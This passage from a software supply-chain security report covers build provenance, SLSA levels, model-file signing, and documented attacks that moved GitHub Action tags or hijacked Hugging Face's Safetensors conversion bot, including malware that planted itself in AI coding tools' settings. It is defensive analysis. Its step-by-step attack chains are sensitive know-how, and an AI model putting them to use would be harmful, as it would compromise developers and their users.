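| Build method | GitHub Actions, on a machine GitHub provides | The project's usual build method |
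| Log date | 3 March 2026 | The announced release date |

Software can check the first row automatically because it has both the file and the hash. Checking the other rows requires some idea of what values to expect. Even without that, the record can save investigators time after an attack by identifying a specific commit and workflow. According to deps.dev, attestations were useful during a security incident at Ultralytics, which makes popular computer vision software.

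### How far to trust the build record

A build record is only as reliable as the system that produces it. If a build script writes its own record, an attacker who controls the script can enter any repository and commit. SLSA (pronounced "salsa", short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework that grades this risk. SLSA's *Build* page defines three levels above zero:

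| Build Level | What the project needs | How hard the record is to forge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A record of who built the package, by what process and from what source; a signature is optional | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the record itself | Takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one |
| 3 | A platform that also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys away from the project's build steps | Takes a flaw that most attackers could not exploit |

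Level 1 can catch honest mistakes. The page's example is a build from a commit that isn't in the official repository, which could happen if a maintainer pinned a fork commit by accident.

Two well-known attacks show what the higher levels add. An intruder at Codecov, a company that makes software-testing tools, used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file where customers downloaded the real one. In SLSA's analysis, a build record would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build. At SolarWinds, which makes network management software, the intruder got into the build platform and added malicious code during each build. A Level 2 record offers less protection against this attack because the compromised platform also signs the record. SLSA says only that the stricter requirements of higher levels would have made forgery harder, which seems about right.

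A level applies to one package, not to its dependencies. `tagger` could reach Build Level 3 while using a dozen packages with no provenance record, which is a serious limitation for AI projects with thousands of dependencies. The framework also does not cover whether the code is well written or whether its producer is honest.

The first version of SLSA explained how producers should create provenance records but not how users should check them. Version 1.0 described this omission as "a large gap", because most of the threats SLSA targets are stopped only when someone compares a record with the expected values.

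### Records for the source itself

A perfect Build Level 3 record for commit `c97e` still wouldn't show how that commit got into the repository. In November 2025 SLSA (2025) released version 1.2, which added a separate Source Track. SLSA's *Source* page describes four levels:

- **Source Level 1:** the project keeps its code in a version control system such as Git.
- **Source Level 2:** the code host preserves the full history and issues a tamper-resistant record of each change, including who made it and when.
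- **Source Level 3:** the host continuously enforces the project's own rules, such as required tests, on the branches and tags the project chooses.
- **Source Level 4:** two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches.

SLSA's Source track defines a tag more strictly than Git does. It requires projects to configure their host so that nobody can move or delete a tag. Labels meant to move, such as `latest`, therefore do not count as tags. The track also forbids replacing a branch's history, so a branch can move only to commits that build on its current one.

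The track could also close the gap that fork commits exploit. For every revision at Level 1 or above, the code host has to issue a short summary with these main fields:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Revision | Commit `c97e` |
| Repository | `fern-lab/tagger` |
| Branches and tags pointing to it at the time | `main`, `v1.1` |
| Level reached | Source Level 3 |

This summary ties the commit to a repository, which a signature on a Git commit does not do. A commit without a summary has Source Level 0. If `mallory` pushes `e6b2` to a fork, a properly working host would not issue a summary placing it in `fern-lab/tagger`, and an installer that required such a summary would reject the commit. This only works if code hosts issue the summaries and installers check them, and the specification can't ensure either.

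Even Level 4 has two weak points. First, projects can permanently exempt trusted automation from the two-person rule. One of SLSA's examples is Dependabot, the GitHub tool that proposed a missing commit to systemd. Second, the host can count only accounts, not the people using them. The LiteLLM attacker held tokens for two engineers, which is enough to satisfy a two-person rule.

### Signing all the files of a model

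A model is usually a folder of files, and publishers often split large weights into pieces called shards. If the publisher signed each shard separately, an attacker could combine genuine shards from different versions, and every signature would still be valid.

The OpenSSF Model Signing format avoids this by signing a list. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, also backs Sigstore. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, explain that Sigstore's model signing and NVIDIA's NGC, a catalog of AI models and software, both sign a manifest of file hashes:

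1. Hash every file in the model's folder.
2. Write the file names and hashes into a manifest, M = {(name₁, H(file₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fileₙ))}.
3. Sign M.

Suppose `fern-lab` releases a model with a settings file and three shards. The signed manifest contains:

| File | Start of hash |
| --- | --- |
| `config.json` | `19f3` |
| `weights-1` | `a6c0` |
| `weights-2` | `52de` |
| `weights-3` | `e871` |

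An attacker who can write to the download server replaces `weights-2` with an altered shard, whose hash starts with `0b94`. The verifier hashes all four files, finds `0b94` where the manifest lists `52de`, and rejects the model. The attacker can try to get around this in several ways:

| What the attacker does | What stops it |
| --- | --- |
| Replaces the shard | Its hash differs from the one in the manifest |
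| Also changes the manifest to list `0b94` | The signature no longer matches the manifest |
| Also signs the new manifest as `mallory` | Only the comparison with the expected identity |
| Uses a genuine `weights-2` from an older version | Its hash differs from the one in the manifest |
| Replaces the shard and deletes the signature | Only a rule that refuses unsigned models |
| Adds a script that the manifest doesn't list | Only a rule that refuses unlisted files |
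| Replaces the shard before `fern-lab` signs | Nothing in the signature |

The rule against unlisted files matters because loading some models runs code from their folders. The signature does not cover copies that others convert from the signed weights, and Liu and Tsai point out that many people run such copies.

### The cost of hashing large models

To verify a model's signature, a computer has to read and hash every byte of the model. Gan and Ghodsi measured how long this takes for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters and a size of about 8.6 GB. Hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. That may be acceptable after a download, but Gan and Ghodsi want to check a model every time it loads, because an insider or intruder could alter the stored copy later. They cite the case of an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance,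 TikTok's owner.

Ordinary hashing is slow mainly because it works through the data in sequence. If h is the basic hashing step and m₁, m₂ and so on are blocks of data, then

sᵢ = h(sᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

and no step can begin until the previous one finishes. Sentry, the system that Gan and Ghodsi built, instead uses a Merkle tree. It hashes every block independently, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one hash remains:

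leafᵢ = h(mᵢ), parent = h(left, right)

With Sentry's standard block size of 8,192 bytes, GPT2-XL has roughly a million blocks and needs about 20 rounds of pairing. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work well because they can do thousands of small calculations at once. They also usually run the model, so the check can happen where the weights already are.

On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, Sentry's fastest design was usually between 11 and 269 times as fast as ordinary hashing on a 64-core AMD processor. It needed 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, while a simpler design needed a second copy of the whole model. The 269-fold speedup was with the SHA-3 hash function. With the more common SHA-256, Sentry's designs were between 1.1 and 30 times as fast as the processor, which has built-in instructions for that function.

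Sentry works only on NVIDIA hardware, and the largest model it was tested on, GPT2-XL, is small by current standards. A Merkle tree also gives a different result from an ordinary hash of the same data, so Sentry couldn't check a model against the file hashes in an existing manifest. The publisher would have to sign the tree's result as well.

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Intel researchers Spoczynski and Melara (2025) say that checking a 100 GB model with SHA-256 can take several minutes on an ordinary processor but only seconds on a GPU. At the slowest rate in Gan and Ghodsi's tests, 100 GB would take about five minutes. But Spoczynski and Melara also estimate that 10,000 models averaging 50 GB would take 50 to 100 hours, or only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. This faster rate seems plausible for a modern processor with SHA-256 instructions,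 so a GPU may save less time than their first comparison suggests.

They also aim to prevent a model from being changed after it is checked but before it is used. If one processor checks the weights and sends them to another, an attacker with access to the memory or connection could change them on the way. Their full design depends on future Intel hardware that would extend a protected area of the processor to the GPU.

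Hashing is unlikely to be the main delay for someone who downloads a model once. Downloading 100 GB over a one-gigabit connection takes more than 13 minutes, which is longer than even the slow estimate for hashing it. Hashing time matters more to companies whose servers load large models many times a day.

### How many packages have attestations

PyPI already had more than 20,000 attestations when it announced them in November 2024 (PyPI, 2024). Sigstore reported that just over 5% of the 360 most downloaded projects on PyPI had begun to publish them.

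PyPI (2025) reported in its review of the following year that 17% of uploads included an attestation. PyPI received more than 3.9 million new files that year, so roughly 660,000 had one. More than 50,000 projects were using trusted publishing, which accounted for more than 20% of uploads.

The share of packages with an attestation is much lower. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (August 2026) looked at the latest version of packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, and found that 2.0% to 6.6% had an attestation, depending on the index. This is consistent with PyPI's figure, because a project that releases every week counts many times among uploads but only once among packages. Many packages have also had no release since attestations became available. Counting releases can be especially misleading on npm, where *A Difference Without a Distinction* found that three packages accounted for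 60% to 71% of the releases in each of three samples.

The share of uploads with attestations better reflects what active projects do now, while the share of packages with them shows how much of an index a rule requiring attestations would exclude. Neither measures how often people install software with an attestation, because a few popular packages account for a large part of all downloads.

The August study also found that between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the index, had no valid address for their source repository. Even if such a package had an attestation, a user would have no official address on the index to use as the expected identity when checking it.

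### Who checks the signatures

Model hubs mostly scan for dangerous content. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares five hubs and lists Hugging Face's protections as scans for malware, leaked secrets and risky code in pickle files, a common format for weights, along with scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. These scans may detect a harmful file, but they don't establish who published it. The list includes no signature check at upload or download.

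Gan and Ghodsi say that existing machine learning systems lack any check of authenticity. NGC's signed manifests are at least a partial exception, though customers still have to verify them. Gan and Ghodsi also note that a model's Hugging Face page may list file checksums if the publisher provides them, but users have no certain way to confirm this information.

Package installers also mostly leave the decision to users. In 2024, PyPI announced an API that installers could use to verify attestations, but its availability doesn't mean that `pip install` uses it. npm has a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, that checks signatures and attestations after a user has installed a package, when an installation script may already have run. NuGet, the index for Microsoft's .NET platform, has supported signatures by package authors since 2018 and by the index since 2019, but *Cryptographic Registry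 Provenance* reports that NuGet's installer does not enforce the index's signature by default.

An installer that refused every package without an attestation would reject at least 93% of the packages on each of the four indexes in the August study. A more realistic default would be to stop when a package that used to have attestations releases a version without one. This check could catch a thief who uploads from a laptop with a stolen password, but not an attacker who uses the project's own workflow, as happened in May 2026 when malicious releases came with valid attestations.

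## Release tags moved to malicious commits, 2025 and 2026

Anyone can make a fork commit appear under an official repository's address, but they then have to get somebody to request it by its hash. An attacker who can move the project's release tags can skip that step, because users' build scripts already request those tags by name, but moving a tag requires write access to the official repository, typically gained with a stolen token.

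A tag can point to a commit the maintainers have never seen. In the example project `fern-lab/tagger`, an attacker with a token stolen from a maintainer could push commit `e6b2` to a fork and then move `v1.1` onto it. The commit would never have gone through a pull request. The branch `main` would stay at `c97e`, so someone reading the project's recent history would find nothing new.

The best-documented cases involve actions, the reusable components of GitHub workflows. The machine that runs a workflow, called a runner, downloads the actions at the start of each run, so a moved tag can affect users on the next run.

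### The route to tj-actions/changed-files

The action `tj-actions/changed-files` lists the files that a commit or pull request has changed. Attackers took it over in March 2025, when more than 23,000 repositories used it. Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an investigation by Unit 42, traced the break-in through two other projects:

1. On 28 November 2024, a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that finds bugs in Java code, added a personal access token to a workflow. Such a token lets a program act as its owner on GitHub. On 6 December the attacker opened a pull request, and the workflow ran the attacker's code with access to the token.
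2. On 11 March 2025, the attacker used this token to invite a throwaway account into SpotBugs' main repository. Two minutes later, the new account uploaded a workflow that collected the repository's secrets, on a branch that existed for one second. One of the secrets was the token of a person who also maintained reviewdog, a group of code review tools.
3. That evening the attacker moved the `v1` tag of `reviewdog/action-setup` to a fork commit. Less than two hours later, the attacker moved it back.
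4. A workflow in `tj-actions/changed-files` used another action that depended on `reviewdog/action-setup`. When the workflow ran, the malicious code stole a token with write access to `tj-actions/changed-files`.

The first target was `agentkit`, a toolkit from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets AI agents make blockchain transactions. Coinbase had begun using version `v39` of `tj-actions/changed-files` there on 7 March. The attacker wrote malware that looked specifically for the `agentkit` repository. Coinbase's workflow ran the malware at 15:10 UTC on 14 March and leaked a token with write access. An outside researcher warned Coinbase, and a maintainer removed the workflow at 16:37. Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack had done no damage.

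Twenty minutes later, at 16:57:45 UTC, the attacker moved all 361 tags (Esler, 2025, *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*). Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066* reports that the tags ranged from `v1` to `v45.0.7` and that the malicious code was still there on 15 March.

This version of the malware searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them in the workflow's log. Anyone can read the log in a public repository, so others besides the attacker could take the secrets. Gil and colleagues could not explain why an attacker who had worked quietly for months would choose such a conspicuous method.

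The security company StepSecurity found the attack on 14 March, when its monitoring tool for runners detected a connection to an unexpected internet address (Sharma, 2025, *Harden-Runner detection*). The tool identified the malware by its behavior, since users had received no warning that the tags had moved. Even a project's maintainers may have no record of such a change, because GitHub's audit log omits tag changes for organizations on its free plan, according to Gil and colleagues.

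TechRadar's *Coinbase targeted after recent Github attacks* reports that 218 other repositories are thought to have been affected, about 1% of those that used the action. A repository could use the action without being affected if it didn't run the action during the attack or had no valuable secrets to leak.

Investigators disagree about where the final malicious commit was. Gil and colleagues say the attacker disguised it as the work of an update bot and added it to one of the bot's real pull requests, which the project then merged automatically. StepSecurity says the commit was in a fork and that nobody merged it. A check for commits that are on no branch would catch the malicious commit only if StepSecurity is right. Gil and colleagues did find fork commits in the earlier attacks on reviewdog and Coinbase.

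### Trivy and the 76 moved tags

Trivy is an open-source scanner that checks software for known security flaws. Its maker, Aqua Security, also publishes `trivy-action`, which runs the scanner in GitHub workflows, and `setup-trivy`, which installs it.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow to steal a privileged token from the Trivy project. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the Trivy team disclosed the attack on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. The official advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), says the replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a working token to steal the new credentials.

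At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags in `trivy-action` and all seven in `setup-trivy`. Some passages in Aqua Security's account, based on an analysis by the security company Socket, give 75. The higher figure seems right, because CrowdStrike reports in *From Scanner to Stealer* that it downloaded and scanned all 77 tags and found malicious code in every one except `0.35.0`.

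CrowdStrike began investigating after its software detected suspicious scripts on several customers' runners. The malware stole credentials and then ran the real scanner, so the workflows appeared to finish normally. The `setup-trivy` tags pointed to malicious commits for about four hours, and the `trivy-action` tags did so for about twelve.

The attacker made a separate commit for each `trivy-action` tag and copied the author, dates and message of the commit the tag had previously pointed to. For example, the commit behind `0.24.0` seemed to be a routine update from July 2024. CrowdStrike found that it was on no branch and could be reached only through the tag.

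GitHub had signed the original commits, but the copies were unsigned. The copies' dates were also impossible, because a commit dated 2021 could have a parent from March 2026. A careful person could have noticed these problems, but a workflow that requests a tag doesn't check signatures or dates.

The same attack also used a fork commit to publish a malicious version of the scanner itself, v0.69.4. The attacker changed Trivy's release workflow to request `actions/checkout` at the hash of an imposter commit, which downloaded malicious source code during the build. Aqua Security says the attacker impersonated Guillermo Rauch to do this, so this is apparently the commit cited earlier as an example of a false author name. The malicious scanner was available for about three hours. On 22 March the attacker used other stolen credentials to put two more malicious versions on Docker Hub.

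### The link to LiteLLM

Malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI in March, five days after attackers moved the Trivy tags. The LiteLLM team believes the break-in started with Trivy, which the project's build pipeline used for security scanning.

Other organizations describe the same route. Google's open-source security team says, in a note included in OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)*, that attackers got in through a Trivy scan in a GitHub workflow. GitLab reports in *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) that an API token had leaked through a compromised Trivy dependency.

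The link to Trivy is therefore fairly well supported, although these organizations may have relied on the same evidence. None of them says whether LiteLLM's pipeline ran a moved `trivy-action` tag or the malicious scanner, so it isn't certain that a moved tag caused the LiteLLM attack.

LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected because its build used pinned dependencies. The company checked its last 20 versions by comparing each PyPI package with the matching Git commit, which would have exposed a package built from different code. It found no sign of malware, and says the outside firm Veria Labs reviewed the versions independently.

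LiteLLM has since started signing its Docker images. It recommends that users specify a full commit hash when downloading the public key used to verify the images. They can specify a release tag instead, but LiteLLM warns that this relies on the tag's protection rules.

### actions-cool and codfish

On 18 May 2026 an attacker moved every tag in two GitHub Actions from the organization `actions-cool`. *actions-cool/issues-helper GitHub Action Compromised* (Sharma, 2026) lists 53 tags in `issues-helper` and 15 in `maintain-one-comment`, each with a different commit. Its introduction mentions a single imposter commit, however, and The Hacker News repeated this.

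Each commit had a message in the maintainers' usual style, but the timestamps revealed that the commits were fake. The attacker had created all 53 commits for `issues-helper` within 3 minutes and 16 seconds, although they were presented as releases from the project's whole history. None was on the main branch. The attacker could have backdated the commits in Git, as the Trivy attacker did.

Sharma doesn't explain how the attacker got write access. According to The Hacker News, the malware sent stolen secrets to the same domain as malware in a recent attack on npm packages. Socket therefore considered the attacks related but was cautious about saying how the attacker first got in. GitHub disabled access to the `issues-helper` repository, citing a violation of its terms of service.

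On 24 June an attacker moved the tags of `codfish/semantic-release-action`, which automates version numbers and release notes. *codfish/semantic-release-action GitHub Action has been compromised* (Prabhu, 2026) gives the number of moved tags as seven in one place and 23 in another. The correct number is probably 23, because Prabhu's table of affected tags has 23 entries. Fifteen of those tags point to the same commit.

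The codfish attacker then locked the moved tags with rulesets, a GitHub feature meant to protect a project's branches and tags. The maintainer could not move the tags back without finding and disabling the attacker's rules. The malware also tried to add itself to the settings of 13 AI coding tools, including Claude Code, so that it would run again when a developer opened an infected project.

### Genuine releases that trigger the same warning

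GitHub's warning for commits on no branch would have been a useful clue in the actions-cool attack, but StepSecurity found that many popular actions also release from such commits. The maintainers typically follow these steps:

1. They create a temporary branch for the release.
2. They run a program that bundles the action's code into files ready to run, and commit the result.
3. They point the release tag at that commit.
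4. They delete the branch.

Deleting the branch keeps the repository tidy, but the release commit is then reachable only from its tag. StepSecurity names three examples:

| Action | Purpose | Public repositories using it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `cloudflare/wrangler-action` | Puts programs on Cloudflare's servers | More than 43,000 |
| `slackapi/slack-github-action` | Connects workflows to Slack | More than 16,000 |
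| `devcontainers/ci` | Runs builds in a prepared development environment | More than 5,000 |

StepSecurity doesn't estimate how common the practice is overall, and it sells replacement actions that it releases from the main branch. But these three cases alone mean that tens of thousands of projects use actions whose genuine releases trigger the warning. People who regularly see the warning on harmless releases will probably learn to ignore it.

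Maintainers could fix this by keeping the release branch or releasing from the main branch. StepSecurity advises users who get an alert to check whether the maintainers published the release in their usual way, compare its contents with the previous release and look for security advisories. These checks are reasonable for one action but a lot of work for a project that uses dozens.

### How a moved tag passes the reachability check

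In the reachability check, zizmor counts both branches and tags, while StepSecurity counts only branches. This table compares the two versions for `fern-lab/tagger`:

| Situation | Branches and tags | Branches only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A workflow pins `e6b2`, which exists only in a fork | Reported | Reported |
| A thief moves `v1.1` to `e6b2`, and a workflow pins that hash | Passes | Reported |
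| The maintainers tag a genuine release and delete its branch | Passes | Reported |
| A thief merges a malicious commit into `main` and moves `v1.1` to it | Passes | Passes |

Neither version can distinguish a moved tag from a genuine release whose branch no longer exists, because in both cases the commit is reachable only from a tag. To tell them apart, a check would need a record of where the tag pointed before.

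A merged commit passes both versions. If Gil and colleagues are right about the final `tj-actions/changed-files` commit, neither would have reported it.

The zizmor check skips workflow lines that name a tag, so it does not warn about the workflows that a moved tag harms directly. It would matter to someone who replaced a tag with its current hash during the attack. zizmor would have accepted the malicious hash until the maintainers repaired the tag. It would have reported the hash after that, but the workflow might already have run.

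### What pinning stops

Pinning to the hash of a good commit is a reliable defense against a moved tag, but Trivy users who had pinned the action weren't all safe. GitHub's advisory distinguishes these cases:

| What the workflow requested | What happened during the attack |
| --- | --- |
| `trivy-action` by any tag from `0.0.1` to `0.34.2` | It ran malware |
| `trivy-action` by the tag `0.35.0` | It ran the genuine action |
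| `trivy-action` by a good hash from after 9 April 2025 | It ran the genuine action |
| `trivy-action` by a good hash from before that date | It ran the genuine action, which could fetch a malicious `setup-trivy` |
| The newest scanner, through the setting `version: latest` | It could download the malicious scanner |

The fourth case arose because older versions of `trivy-action` referenced `setup-trivy` by tag, so a user who pinned `trivy-action` had not pinned `setup-trivy`. The attacker reached `tj-actions/changed-files` through a similar chain. The last row shows that pinning an action to a hash fixes its own code but not the programs it downloads while running.

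A pin can also point to the wrong commit. Trivy's altered release workflow, for example, referenced an imposter commit by its hash. The reachability check works well here because the commit was not reachable from any official tag or branch.

The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* discusses a related objection, that someone who pins an action today may pick a commit that an attacker has already compromised. The foundation still recommends that projects with many unpinned actions pin them first and build a habit of checking hashes later, since requiring a manual check of every hash would discourage many teams from pinning at all. This seems right for most projects, because pinning limits the risk to the times when someone chooses or updates a hash, instead of every time the tag moves.

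Tools such as Dependabot propose new hashes when an action has a new version, but a reviewer who always accepts them loses much of the benefit of pinning. The foundation considers a proposal that changes the hash but not the version number a warning sign, because the tag may have moved. It also advises reviewers to be suspicious if the new commit is older than the tag it supposedly belongs to.

Few projects pinned all their actions when `tj-actions/changed-files` was attacked. *Pin GitHub Actions*, a survey of the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, found in June 2025 that only 3% fully followed this practice. About 40% of the repositories didn't use GitHub Actions and were left out of its chart. In *Action Required*, Kubo, Kanei and colleagues studied 338,812 public repositories and surveyed more than 100 developers, and also found very low use of GitHub's recommended security practices.

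### Protected tags and immutable releases

Each user has to pin separately, but maintainers can protect all their users by stopping tags from moving. GitHub offers two main ways to do this.

The first is a ruleset that forbids anyone to move or delete version tags. The Eclipse Foundation recommends it because projects can apply it immediately, including to tags that have no release page. But an attacker who gains the right to edit the rules can remove them. The codfish attacker had enough access to create rules, so an existing ruleset might not have helped that project much. It would protect better against a stolen token that can upload code but not change the repository's settings.

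The second is an immutable release, whose tag and files GitHub locks once it is published. GitHub announced a public preview on 26 August 2025 in *Releases now support immutability in public preview* (2025), and general availability on 28 October in *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025).

A maintainer has to switch the feature on for a repository or an organization. According to GitHub's *Immutable releases*, a guide to the feature, publication then works as follows:

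1. The maintainer creates a draft release and attaches all its files. This has to happen first because nobody can add files later.
2. The maintainer publishes the draft.
3. GitHub locks the tag to its current commit and blocks changes to the files.
4. GitHub creates a signed release attestation that records the tag, the commit hash and the files, so users can check their downloads against it.

A maintainer can still delete the release and then its tag, but GitHub won't let anyone reuse the tag name, even if someone deletes the repository and creates another with the same name. A thief could therefore delete version 1.1 of `tagger` but not replace it with a different version 1.1.

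The lock covers only releases that a project publishes after turning the feature on, so older releases and tags without a release can still be changed. Many actions offer a rolling tag, such as `v5`, that maintainers move to each new version in the 5 series. A project can't lock a tag it needs to move, so users who follow `v5` don't get this protection.

It is unclear how many projects use immutable releases. Some have adopted them widely. The PHP framework Yii, for example, announced in *Immutable releases turned on* that it had enabled them for all its GitHub repositories. In *Extend release checks to also recommend immutable releases*, a user of the note-taking app Obsidian pointed out that its automated plugin review didn't check for them.

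### Why one Trivy tag survived

The attacker moved every `trivy-action` tag except `0.35.0`. According to GitHub's advisory, immutable releases protected that tag because the project had enabled them on 4 March, before publishing the version. The Eclipse Foundation goes further, calling it the only tag the attacker "could not replace."

Aqua Security's account gives a second explanation, based on Socket's analysis, that the attacker left the `0.35.0` tag alone on purpose. The tag already pointed to the newest genuine commit, which the attacker used as the base for each malicious one, and moving the tag might have drawn attention to the latest release.

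Both explanations could be true. GitHub's lock should have blocked an attempt to move the tag, but none of these accounts reports that the attacker tried. The survival of `0.35.0` is consistent with the lock working, but it is weak evidence that the lock defeated the attack, because it is only one tag and the attacker may have had other reasons to avoid it. GitHub's description of how the lock works is a better reason to use it.

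Aqua Security also noticed that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the malicious tags, and warns that the badge doesn't prevent someone from moving a tag. This seems to contradict GitHub's guide, but the order of events could explain it. The old releases weren't locked when the attacker moved their tags. Aqua Security suspects that the attacker then published them as immutable releases, which would have locked the malicious versions. A locked release has the badge even if the maintainers didn't choose its contents.

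Aqua Security's team deleted the malicious tags, but because of the lock it couldn't create new ones with the same names. It published replacements with a `v` in front, such as `v0.34.0` for `0.34.0`, so users of the old tags had to edit their workflows. When GitHub last updated the advisory on 30 March, three of the old versions were still missing.

An immutable release stops an attacker from changing an old version, but anyone who controls the release process can still publish a malicious new one. The main Trivy repository had immutable releases enabled from 3 March, but on 19 March the attacker published v0.69.4 there as a new release, and users who asked for the latest version received it. The Eclipse Foundation is therefore too optimistic when it argues that if every tag had been immutable, the attacker would have had stolen credentials "and nothing useful to do with them."

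## Model hubs: reused names, copied pages and code that loads with a model

A download from Hugging Face that names no version gets the newest commit, so an attacker who gains write access to a repository often doesn't need to move a tag. Attackers without access to the official repository can take over a name that its owner has abandoned, or copy a well-known model's page. Flaws in Hugging Face's own Python libraries have also let models run code that the user had refused.

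### From a model name to files on disk

Suppose `fern-lab` also publishes a model on Hugging Face, under the name `fern-lab/tagger-model`. A program typically loads it with the `from_pretrained` function in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. The program can specify which revision to load. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* lists four kinds of revision: a branch, a tag, a pull request or a full commit hash. If the program doesn't specify one, the library downloads the latest version from `main`.

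Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes what then happens on the user's computer. If `main` points to commit `41d7`, the library does the following in a folder called `models--fern-lab--tagger-model`:

1. It writes the full hash of `41d7` into a small text file named `main`.
2. It saves each file under a hash of the file's contents. Large files get a SHA-256 hash, and files that Git tracks directly get a SHA-1 hash.
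3. It creates a folder named after the commit, with links that give the saved files their ordinary names, such as `config.json`.

When `fern-lab` publishes a new version as commit `77c0`, the next download by name updates the text file and creates a second commit folder. A program that specifies the full hash of `41d7` keeps using the old folder. Hugging Face doesn't accept hashes abbreviated to seven characters, so it avoids the short-hash collisions that GitHub had to fix in its workflows.

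The cache identifies the owner only by name. If somebody else takes over `fern-lab`, the new owner's files will go into the same folder as the old owner's.

### Pull requests inside the official repository

Contributors on GitHub usually work in forks, but Hugging Face doesn't use forks for pull requests. Contributors upload their changes directly to the target repository, under a label such as `refs/pr/3`, according to *Pull requests and Discussions*. *Introducing Pull Requests and Discussions* says the company chose this design so that people wouldn't have to create a fork for each new version of a model or dataset.

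An ordinary clone leaves these changes out, but anyone can request them. The download guide even has an example that loads a file from pull request 3. A stranger's proposal can therefore load under the official model's name before the owner has accepted it, much like a fork commit on GitHub:

| | Fork commit on GitHub | Pull request on Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the files are | In a store that the original shares with its forks | In the original repository, under `refs/pr/3` |
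| What a user has to request | The official name and the commit's full hash | The official name and `refs/pr/3` |
| Does an ordinary clone include it? | No | No |
| Can the owner see it? | Only by hearing of it some other way | Yes, in the repository's community tab |

Hugging Face's version is easier to notice. The owner can see the proposal and can turn off pull requests in the repository's settings, and a reviewer who finds `refs/pr/3` in a script can tell it refers to a pull request. But a script could probably request the same proposal by its commit hash, since the cache records a hash for every pull request it downloads. The reviewer would then see a 40-character hash that doesn't show it came from a pull request. A tool that checks whether a pinned commit belongs to a model's official history should therefore count only branches and tags.

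### The Safetensors conversion bot

Many older models store their weights in pickle files. These files contain instructions for rebuilding data, and the instructions can call functions, so loading a file can run an attacker's code. Hugging Face developed Safetensors as a replacement format that holds only the weights.

The AI research group EleutherAI hired Trail of Bits to review the safetensors library in March 2023 and published the results as *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The format did well, but Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) also reports that the tool for converting older PyTorch models could run arbitrary code, because it has to open the unsafe file before it can write a safe one.

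Hugging Face offered this conversion as a public service. A user entered the name of any public repository, even one they didn't own, and an official account called SFconvertbot opened a pull request there with the converted weights.

In February 2024 the AI security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could misuse the service. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes this sequence:

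1. The attacker submits a PyTorch model that contains malicious code.
2. The service opens the model, and the code runs in the same container that holds the bot's access token.
3. The code sends the token to the attacker's server.
4. The attacker uses the token to open pull requests as SFconvertbot, in any repository on the site.

HiddenLayer confirmed that its code ran in the real service and could contact an outside server, but it didn't take the token. It also built a similar service and found that a change to that service's running program survived a page refresh. An attacker might therefore have been able to alter other people's models as the real service converted them.

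Many owners would have trusted such a pull request. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. One Google image model had 3.8 million downloads in the previous month, and the only pull request the model's owners had accepted was the bot's. Nobody can review weights by reading them, so a substituted model would have been hard to spot. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the Google model, and it was speculating when it suggested that someone might already have exploited the service.

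Some users could receive the bot's files before a repository's owner had accepted them. Under a change to Transformers called *Make using safetensors files automated*, a program that asked for Safetensors weights could get them from an open pull request if the repository itself had none. If necessary, the library also asked the service to create the pull request. For public repositories it accepted only pull requests from the bot, but someone who stole the bot's token could have used this feature to give people different weights under the official model's name.

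HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, so that the company could shut the service down or add safeguards. HiddenLayer doesn't describe a fix. Hugging Face still listed the service as running in mid-2024, but the listing doesn't show whether the company had repaired it. At about the same time, Hugging Face suspected that intruders had obtained some of the secrets stored on Spaces, the platform where the conversion service ran, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*. The warning doesn't connect that break-in to the bot.

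### Model names that someone else can claim

When an organization deletes its Hugging Face account, its name becomes available again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a study from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes two situations in which an attacker can exploit this. For example, an organization called `fern-lab` that publishes `fern-lab/tagger-model` might delete its account, or it might first transfer the model to a new organization, such as `fern-ai`. In both cases, the attacker registers `fern-lab` again and uploads a different model as `fern-lab/tagger-model`.

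| | `fern-lab` deletes its account | `fern-lab` transfers the model, then deletes its account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Download by name before the takeover | Fails with a "not found" error | Hugging Face redirects it to `fern-ai/tagger-model` |
| Download by name after the takeover | Gets the attacker's model | Gets the attacker's model |
| Download by name and original commit hash after the takeover | Fails | Fails |

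The transfer is more dangerous because users get no warning. Their programs keep working, first through the redirect and then with the attacker's model. If users pin the original commit, their programs fail with an error instead, because the attacker's repository doesn't contain that commit. If the attacker re-uploads the original history, the programs load the original, harmless files.

People can be exposed to this without ever visiting Hugging Face, because cloud companies offer its models in their own catalogs. Saraf and Balassiano found models with deleted owners in three of them:

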